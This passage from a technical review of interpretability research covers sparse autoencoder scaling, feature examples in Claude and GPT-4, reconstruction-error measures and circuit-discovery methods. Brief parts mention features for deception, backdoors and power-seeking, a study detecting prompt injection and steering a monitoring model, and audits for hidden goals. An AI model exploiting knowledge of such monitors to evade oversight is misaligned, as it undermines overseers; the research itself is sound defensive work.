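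Goodfire next studied Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from one layer over 3 billion tokens. Its engineers modified software for serving models to copy out activations while the model read existing text. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines finished in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. The compressed activations took up 33 terabytes. These figures exclude training the SAE.

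| Source | Model | Largest dictionary | Training tokens | Published computing or storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | 34 million | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, size undisclosed | 16 million | 40 billion | SAE split into 512 parts |
| McDougall and colleagues; Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 1 million | Not given | 110 petabytes |
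| *Qwen-Scope*; Alibaba Cloud | Seven Qwen models, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 128,000 | 0.5 billion | Not given |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | Not given | 3 billion | 33 terabytes; about 480 GPU-hours to collect activations |

Covering one layer of a huge model can evidently require less storage than covering every layer of a small one. Gemma Scope 2 required storing 110 petabytes of data, more than 3,000 times what Goodfire stored for Kimi.

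### Bridges, bugs and backdoors

Templeton and colleagues checked whether a concept was present when its feature fired, and whether changing the feature changed the output to match.

Their best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the bridge, including in Russian, Korean and Greek. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Its weaker activations were less specific, and some were on other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Adding or suppressing a feature's direction while the model runs is called steering.

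One feature responded to programming errors. It fired on a Python variable misspelled as "rihgt", on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. Clamping the feature high made Claude report an error in code that had none. When the code did have a bug, clamping the feature to a negative value made Claude predict the output the code would have produced without it.

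Features can also reveal intermediate steps. Claude completes "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". The team ablated the active features one at a time, and the five with the largest effects on this answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation strength and the California feature 97th, so looking only at the strongest activations would have missed most of this. Templeton and colleagues admit that they picked a favourable example. On some other prompts, the important features only described the input or the output.

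*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports safety-related features for security flaws, backdoors, bias, flattery, deception and the pursuit of power. The backdoor feature also activated on pictures of hidden cameras. Steering showed that such features affect what Claude writes. But the paper warns against reading much into their existence, since a model needs a concept of lying to understand a novel, and it did not show that any of the features was useful for safety.

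The GPT-4 dictionary contained features for technical concepts such as algebraic rings, and others that activated on the same concept in several languages. However, Gao and colleagues report that when they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, a large fraction of the features were not yet specific to one concept.

Developers have since used features to fix faults. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the active features by strength and found one for Chinese text near the top. With that feature suppressed, the answer stayed in English. Goodfire steered the written reasoning of Kimi K2 Thinking as the model produced it.

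### Reconstruction error as lost training compute

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and the FVE does not measure how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. Researchers therefore replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ while the model runs, so that the later layers use x̂, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

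Many papers convert the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE the loss with the SAE inserted, and L₀ the loss with the whole activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream breaks the model, so L₀ is very large and almost any SAE looks good. One commenter on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of notes by an interpretability researcher, gives the example of an intact loss of 2, a loss of 3 with the SAE and a loss of 13 with zeros. The SAE recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11 of the loss, or 91 per cent, even though a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability.

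Gao and colleagues proposed instead measuring how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts only as well as the one with the SAE inserted. The estimate comes from a scaling curve, which shows how the loss of a family of models falls as training compute increases. Suppose the loss is 2.4 for a model trained with a hundredth of the full compute, 2.2 with a tenth and 2.0 with all of it. If inserting an SAE raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, the resulting model is equivalent to one trained with a tenth of the compute. If L₀ is 13, the same SAE has a loss recovered of 10.8/11, or 98.2 per cent.

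The numbers in this example are invented, but OpenAI found the same pattern with GPT-4. OpenAI's SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by the older measure, but by the new one, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

Bushnaq argues that many people outside the field do not realize how large this drop is. OpenAI's 10 per cent was the best result Bushnaq knew of at the time, and Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs kept between 1 and 10 per cent, or less. These figures are for one SAE at one layer. Tracing how features in different layers interact requires inserting several SAEs, and the damage may add up.

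The conversion requires a scaling curve for the model in question, and one person who replied to Bushnaq wrote that the right curve is typically hard to find. Bushnaq also received replies that SAEs can be useful despite the loss and that researchers should judge them by how they perform on practical tasks. Bushnaq points out that a good score doesn't prove much, because the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly without explaining anything.

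Still, the result limits what a dictionary can explain about a leading model. Developers spend ten times as much on training to gain abilities that the smaller model lacks. If the SAE's error removes about as much predictive power as the extra training adds, some of those abilities may depend on the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out.

A bigger dictionary would reduce the reconstruction error, but might not eliminate it. Gao and colleagues found that their measurements fitted best if part of the error stayed constant however many features they added. They suggest that activations may contain structure or noise that sparse features cannot capture. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* is about this remaining error. Gao and colleagues also found that larger subject models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so a dictionary that is large enough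 for one generation of models may be too small for the next.

### Dead, split and missing features

Some features stop firing during training and never recover. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire once in 10 million tokens. In their smallest dictionary, 2 per cent of the features were dead, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left about 12 million working features out of 34 million. Labelling those 12 million and testing each label on 100 passages would cost about $73,000 at the prices Paulo and colleagues report.

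Dead features waste computation, but engineers have largely solved the problem. Gao and colleagues started each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions. They also added a second loss term that trains the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed, which increased computation by only about 10 per cent. In their largest dictionary, 7 per cent of the features were dead, compared with up to 90 per cent in tests without these measures. The Qwen Team used the same extra loss term and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all its SAEs.

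Splitting is harder to fix because it is unclear how finely a dictionary should divide a concept. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. None of these is wrong, but the number of "concepts" a researcher finds depends on the dictionary size they choose. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together so that the smaller ones keep the general concepts. McDougall and colleagues still list whether this resolves splitting as an open question.

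Dictionaries lack features for many concepts that the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. They also compared which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had features with how often the words for them appear. They found that a dictionary with N working features has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in N tokens, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary.

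By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. If the residual stream has 5,000 entries, each feature takes 10,000 parameters, so the dictionary would have 10 trillion parameters for one layer. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for rare and dangerous knowledge, although a dictionary can sometimes represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. For example, it could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

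### Curved structures and competing descriptions

Each SAE feature is a single direction in the model's activation space, but a model may arrange related concepts along a curve. In 2026 Goodfire argued that SAEs represent such curved structures with many separate features, each covering a small part.

To see why this could happen, suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, with 23:00 next to midnight. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to rebuild any point exactly, but most points need two of them at once. A point halfway between "up" and "right" activates both at 0.71, which adds 1.41 to the sparsity penalty. A feature pointing straight at that point would add only 1. Given enough spare features, training therefore favours a separate one for each part of the circle. If there were 24, a researcher could correctly label each with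 its hour without learning that the model arranges the hours in a loop.

Bushnaq objects more generally that a model's features need not fit into any single dictionary. In Bushnaq's thought experiment, a model represents a thousand animals in a space with only fifty dimensions, which stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some of the model's circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use the size attribute, which also applies to houses. An SAE could describe the activation as a mixture of animals or as a mixture of attributes. Either description is complete, so adding the two would count everything twice.

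A dictionary of animals makes the elephant circuit look simple, but it makes the size circuit appear to have a thousand small connections, one to each animal. With a dictionary of attributes, the elephant circuit looks complicated instead. One commenter replied that the attributes are the real units and that "elephant" is just a common bundle of them. Bushnaq answered that some circuits read the elephant direction specifically, and that an analyst who worked only with attributes would struggle to recognize them. Nobody in the exchange had measured how common such circuits are in real models.

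*Methodological disaster zone*, a text from Stanford, argues that even if an SAE had no reconstruction error, a different set of features might do just as well at the same sparsity. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the concepts the model uses.

### Simpler methods as competitors

If SAEs find the right units, they should help with practical work. Google DeepMind published negative results on this in March 2025. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI safety, SAEs did worse than simple probes on downstream tasks, and DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority.

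The toy dictionary from the start of this section suggests why a probe might outperform a classifier that reads SAE features. Suppose the third entry of the activation, which the SAE lost, shows whether a request is harmful. A probe that reads the activation directly can use that entry, but no classifier that reads only the four features can recover it. A probe is also trained for a specific task, whereas the SAE learned its features from general text. To train a probe, however, someone must know what to look for and collect labelled examples of it.

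SAEs face similar competition in steering. Researchers can compute a steering vector without training a dictionary, for example by taking the difference between a model's average activations on polite and on rude texts. AxBench, a benchmark from the Stanford NLP Group, reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. McDougall and colleagues also acknowledge that a full set of SAEs is expensive compared with probes and steering vectors.

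DeepMind nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its negative results. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less enthusiastic about inventing new kinds of SAE and more interested in using existing ones to trace large circuits and debug strange behaviour in real models. They also ask other researchers to find tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines.

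The Qwen Team argues for SAEs because one dictionary can serve many purposes. The team used its dictionary features to steer models, spot benchmarks that test the same abilities, classify toxic text in several languages, and reduce unwanted language-switching and endless repetition during training. Each new question would require training another probe, so a dictionary may be worth the high initial expense for a developer with many questions. However, the two steering examples in *Qwen-Scope* are single cases, and the team does not compare them with a steering vector or a better prompt.

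SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. The engineers who saw Qwen drift into Chinese could rank the active features and find a likely cause without first collecting examples. A later section covers audits for hidden goals, which test this use under controlled conditions.

Work on new designs has also continued. Ordinary SAEs treat each token separately, although a text's topic may stay the same for pages. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature carry part of its activation forward from one token to the next:

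hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here aₜ is the feature's new activation at token t, hₜ is the value the decoder uses, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns for each feature (unrelated to the λ in the sparsity penalty). If λ is 0.9 and a feature fires once with strength 10, its value is 1 at that token, 0.9 at the next and 0.81 at the one after. Most features faded quickly, but a few lasted much longer and tracked the subject of the text. A probe using the slowest features predicted the subject nearly as well as one using features the researchers had selected using subject labels.

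Luo and colleagues also tested the slow features on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model is asked to process. The features still indicated the attack long after the injected passage, and changing them altered the judgement of a model monitoring for such attacks. The main experiments used dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, which are far smaller than the models companies deploy.

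## Finding circuits by switching parts of a model off

Even a perfect dictionary for one layer would not explain how the layers work together to produce an answer. To find that out, researchers trace circuits. The earliest methods use the attention heads and MLP layers that the model already has, so they need no learned features. Later sections cover circuits built from learned features and from single neurons.

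### The hand-traced circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, and the gap between the two scores, known as the logit difference, averaged 3.56.

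The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each of the model's 144 heads, they replaced what the head sends directly to the output with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference. Once they had found the heads that affect the output, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on towards the input.

The researchers ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. At the second "John", "duplicate token" heads detect that the name has appeared before. "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the last token, where it makes the "name mover" heads give less weight to "John" and most weight to "Mary", which they copy into the prediction. Two further groups detect the repetition by another route, and one lowers the score of the correct name, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The last group contains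 backups, which took over when the researchers ablated all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

With every head outside the circuit set to its average activation, the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. It did worse on a harder test, where the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the two. For the worst sets of heads they found, the gap in logit difference was 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference. The circuit can do the task, but it leaves out other ways the model can do it.

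The project took five researchers, who designed separate experiments for the different groups of heads and still skipped some checks for lack of time. They did not analyze the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task without them.

### ACDC cuts one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the most repetitive part of this work. A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and how finely to divide the model. Their algorithm, ACDC, then does the patching:

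1. Draw the model as a graph. Each head and each MLP layer is a node, with a connection to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream.
2. Start at the output and pick one incoming connection. Replace what it carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with other names.
3. Run the model and compare its output probabilities with the original ones. If the difference has grown by less than a threshold, leave the connection cut. Otherwise restore it.
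4. Repeat this for every other connection, moving back towards the input.

The rule in the third step is:

leave the connection cut if D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, H′ is H without the connection, and τ is the threshold. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are the same.

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 80 per cent and "John" 20 per cent, and τ is 0.05. Cutting one connection changes this to 70 and 30. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.026, which is less than τ, so ACDC leaves the connection cut. Cutting a second connection changes the probabilities to 40 and 60. The divergence rises by 0.309, to 0.335. This increase is more than τ, so ACDC restores the second connection.

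The outcome can depend on the order of the cuts. If two connections carry the same information, cutting the first changes nothing, and the second then looks essential. The resulting circuit can therefore leave out backups like those in the IOI circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already traced by hand. GPT-2 small uses one of these circuits to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 belonged to the hand-traced circuit. That circuit has 262 connections in their version, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them, but those it found involved every type of component in it.

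An ACDC run on the IOI task took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor. It found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed, and these nine were sufficient for the task. It missed the heads that lower the correct name's score. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found them, but the circuit grew to 443 connections and included several heads that were not on the list.

ACDC's accuracy also depended on the metric. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the hand-traced circuit, it scored 0.85 on the year task with KL divergence, but only 0.46 with the metric the original researchers had designed for that task.

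### Thousands of runs become millions

ACDC reruns the model on every prompt for each connection it tests. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, which gives about 12,000 connections, or 32,000 if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. Since each part connects to nearly every later one, the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of parts.

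Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind released in 2022, has 80 layers of 64 heads. That makes about 13 million connections, over 1,100 times as many as in GPT-2 small, and each run of the model takes about 600 times as much computing. Scaled up in proportion, the eight-minute IOI search would take about 90,000 GPU-hours, or ten years on one GPU, to find one circuit.

Testing smaller parts of a model takes more runs because there are more of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that testing every neuron of Chinchilla at every position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs.

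### Attribution patching estimates every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Neel Nanda proposed it, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to connections, which they called edge attribution patching (EAP). The formula is:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here, a is the activation on the original prompt and a′ is the activation on the corrupted one. The gradient g is the rate at which the chosen metric, such as the logit difference, changes when a changes slightly. If a is 2, a′ is 5 and g is −0.4, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × −0.4 = −1.2.

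One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) on each of the two prompts gives every a and a′. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives every g. These three passes score all the connections for a pair of prompts, however many connections there are. EAP keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores.

EAP agreed with the hand-traced circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, although its individual estimates were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained 27 per cent of the variation in the true patching effects and were typically about twice the true size. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), EAP still works because selecting connections requires only ranking them correctly. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the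 rest.

The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose that a later part of the model outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, and that the metric equals this output. If patching moves the input from −1 to 3, the true effect is 3, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at −1 is zero. Attention has similar flat regions. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change makes almost no difference, but a large one may move the weight to other tokens.

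EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its metric because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradients there are all zero.

The usual correction, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two ends. With five evenly spaced points in the example (−0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3), the gradient is 0 at the first and 1 at the others. The average is 0.8, so the estimate is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, close to the true value of 3.

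*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the standard version, EAP-IG, moves the model's input in steps from the corrupted prompt to the original one. With five steps, it takes about five times as much compute as EAP. A second version moves the activations of each layer separately, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers as well.

Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, which occurs when a part affects the output in two opposing ways. Suppose a head raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 per cent too large, the estimated total is 0.1, and the head looks unimportant. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, so that the opposing effects no longer always cancel. They handle flat regions in attention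 by recomputing the attention weights exactly, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

They also recommend checking the highest-ranked parts with real patching. This reveals parts whose estimated importance was too high, but it misses important parts wrongly ranked near the bottom, because those are never checked. In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching followed by these checks found the most important parts in fewer passes than any alternative they tried.

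### Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads, and later models

Before these faster methods were common, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether circuit analysis would work on a large model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They studied how Chinchilla, when answering multiple-choice questions, gets from the answer's text to the matching letter, but not how it knows the answer. A version with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while the full model did so 68 per cent of the time.

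The researchers avoided millions of runs by measuring how much each part of Chinchilla adds directly to the final scores. These scores are essentially a sum of contributions from every head and MLP layer, so one run per prompt is enough to measure them all. Out of 5,200 parts, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) made up 80 per cent of the positive contributions. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a run on a different question, Chinchilla mostly gave the answer to that question.

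The most informative of these were the "correct letter" heads, which give a high weight to the right letter and copy it into the prediction. To choose a letter, each head matches one set of activations against another. The researchers used a statistical method to reduce these activations to three dimensions, and the simplified version worked as well as the original on ordinary questions. They guessed that the three dimensions encode which item in a list a letter stands for. When they tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the explanation was incomplete.

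Lieberum and colleagues did not trace most of the earlier circuit and had no satisfying explanation for why the two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects. They described the manual work as very labour-intensive and called for more automation.

A 2024 study of models up to Llama 70B, listed in the survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), found that a small number of attention heads carry information about a task demonstrated in the prompt.

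Searches over individual connections have been run only on smaller models. Edge pruning, an alternative to ACDC and EAP, learns a value between 0 and 1 for every connection, with a penalty for keeping too many. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge pruning scaled to CodeLlama-13B, and that in GPT-2 it needed fewer than half as many connections as ACDC or EAP for the same faithfulness.

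*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used patching on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to find the attention heads through which a cue in the prompt pushes a model towards a particular answer letter. The largest model was Qwen-14B, a fifth the size of Chinchilla. The search covered only attention heads in about 40 per cent of the layers.

### A benchmark for circuit methods

Until 2025, most papers measured their circuits in their own way, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark specifies which corrupted prompts to use and withholds part of the test data.

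Its measure of faithfulness is:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit patched from the corrupted prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If the full model scores 3.5, the fully patched model −0.5 and the circuit 2.7, then f = (2.7 − (−0.5))/(3.5 − (−0.5)) = 3.2/4 = 0.8.

Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. The benchmark plots f against size and scores the method by the area between this curve and the line f = 1. A score of 0 is best and means that the circuits match the full model at every size.

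| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen 0.5B, IOI | Llama 8B, IOI | Llama 8B, arithmetic | Llama 8B, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole heads and layers | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

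EAP-IG did best on average, though plain EAP beat it on the harder science questions. Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because patching was so slow that they used fewer prompts. It also tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are cut together.

These scores make the methods look better than they are, because most of the area comes from large circuits. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 1 per cent of the connections, and worked perfectly from 2 per cent upwards, would still score about 0.01. In Llama-3.1 8B, 1 per cent of the connections is thousands, far more than a person could interpret one by one. ACDC's circuit for the year task contained 0.2 per cent of GPT-2's connections.

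A second score uses the area under the curve and rewards circuits for doing the task well, even better than the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams tried to improve on the benchmark's results. Averaging several methods raised this score for GPT-2 on IOI from 1.85 to 2.43. A score of 1 means matching the full model, so the new circuits were better at the task but less like GPT-2.

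Another team improved several scores on the smaller models with a method that, among other steps, discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of prompts. But on Llama's colour questions, the method did worse than EAP-IG, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14 (lower is better).

The benchmark also tests how well methods find a single concept inside an activation. On that test, SAE features did no better than the activation's ordinary entries.

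### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model can greatly change a circuit's score. They conclude that the score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

ACDC's accuracy depended on what it used to replace a model's activations. Its agreement with the hand-traced IOI circuit was 0.87 when it used activations from corrupted prompts and 0.54 when it used zeros. On a toy model built to reverse lists, whose circuit is known exactly, zeros recovered the circuit perfectly, while corrupted activations scored 0.20.

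The two ablations remove different information. Replacing the names in an IOI sentence removes the identity of the names but keeps the grammar, so any part that only processes grammar seems unnecessary. Replacing a part's output with zeros removes all the information in that output. The circuit researchers find therefore depends partly on the ablation, and a faithfulness score means little unless they also report which ablation they used.

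Faithfulness scores can also fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit of learned features in a small model. The circuit's logit difference was more than three times the full model's. A circuit in a Gemma model scored 0.07.

Agreement with a hand-traced circuit is no more reliable as a test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) examined the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the heads and layers in the hand-traced IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was zero, while the equivalent circuit for the year task scored 51 per cent. This weakens the early evidence for both ACDC and EAP, which relied largely on such agreement.

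EAP sometimes fails to find a good circuit. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies how models close brackets in code. The researchers first tried approximate methods, but the resulting circuits were not reasonably faithful. They went back to real patching and limited the computation by testing only attention heads and keeping every MLP layer in the circuit.

### One template, one circuit

Conmy and colleagues ran their IOI experiments on 50 sentences from a single template. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, all with the same basic structure. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, "Mary", GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. They had reason to expect this weakness, because in their account of the circuit the model relies on detecting the repeated name. But the account did not fully explain why the S-inhibition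 heads now also gave weight to the second "Mary".

More recent studies check for this problem. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. It then tested whether the circuits stayed the same across samples of prompts, worked on variants of the task and did better than random connections.

Templates are popular partly because patching requires pairs of prompts that match word for word except in the detail under study. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that such pairs are easy to write for IOI but much harder to write for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps. For example, an auditor investigating why a model misled a user over a long conversation has no obvious corrupted version of that conversation to compare with the original.

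A researcher who has a reliable circuit still has to work out what its parts do. ACDC and EAP return a list of connections without labels. Wang and colleagues used separate experiments to work out the roles of the heads in the IOI circuit, but they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

AI systems could take over some of this interpretation, but the famous circuits are now poor tests of whether they can, because a model may already know the published results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers asked GPT-5 about the IOI circuit, it described the name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory, without running any experiments, and wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic.

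## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that builds circuits from learned features instead of whole heads and layers, so that researchers can label each part. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and how strongly, when the model generated one output token.

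### Features that write to many layers

SAE features are hard to join into circuits. The MLP's neurons sit between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one, and each neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. Adding 1 to a neuron's total input changes nothing if the total is −3, but raises the output by 1 if the total is already positive. One feature's contribution to another therefore has no fixed size. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the neurons with sparse features that approximate the MLP layer.

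Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, as an SAE feature does, but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

ŷ(L) = Σ aᵢ dᵢ(L), summed over all features i that read at layer L or earlier

Here ŷ(L) is the reconstructed MLP output at layer L, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ(L) is the vector that this feature writes at layer L. As with an SAE, training balances reconstruction error against sparsity, but here the error is summed over all layers.

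The CLT's graphs are shorter because its features can write to many layers. Models often repeat a piece of information layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, need a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The CLT reduced this to features in layer 1. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the CLT's graph does not show. If the model does work that way, the CLT gives the wrong mechanism.

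The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 features were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

### Error terms and frozen attention

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with the CLT gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer research model. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases, on a test set limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

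To explain a single answer, the researchers build a local replacement model that is valid for only one prompt. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction as a fixed error term. They freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run, so each head moves information between the same tokens in the same proportions. They also freeze the normalization, which divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before each layer reads it.

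The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the CLT is good. If the CLT had learned nothing, the error terms would contain the whole MLP output and the match would still be exact. Judging the CLT requires measuring how much of the answer comes from features and how much from error terms.

### Why the contributions add up

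With attention and normalization frozen, the only steps left between one feature and the next are multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The contribution of a source feature to a target feature is:

contribution = a × w

Here a is the source's activation, and w is a weight that combines every direct route from source to target, through the residual stream and through attention heads. The target's input is the sum of all the contributions, and it becomes the target's activation if it exceeds the target's threshold.

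In a hypothetical graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a "say Austin" feature on the last token has three inputs. The first is a "Texas" feature on the token "Dallas", with an activation of 4. With full attention on that token, one head would pass on 1 unit per unit of activation, but its attention weight is 0.5, so the feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.2. The total is 3, and two thirds of it comes from "Texas".

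Halving the "Texas" activation would halve its contribution to 1 and lower the total to 2. In the real model, the same change might also reduce the head's weight on "Dallas", perhaps from 0.5 to 0.3, which would lower the contribution to 0.6. The sums are exact only because the method leaves out such changes.

A complete graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error term and likely output token. The program computes the contributions to each target node with one backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections.

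### Pruning and grouping

A pruning algorithm removes most of the graph. It takes the absolute value of each contribution and rescales these values so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. It then sums each node's influence on the output over all paths. Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60 per cent of its input from "say Austin" and 40 per cent directly from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets half of its own input from "Texas". The total influence of "Texas" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

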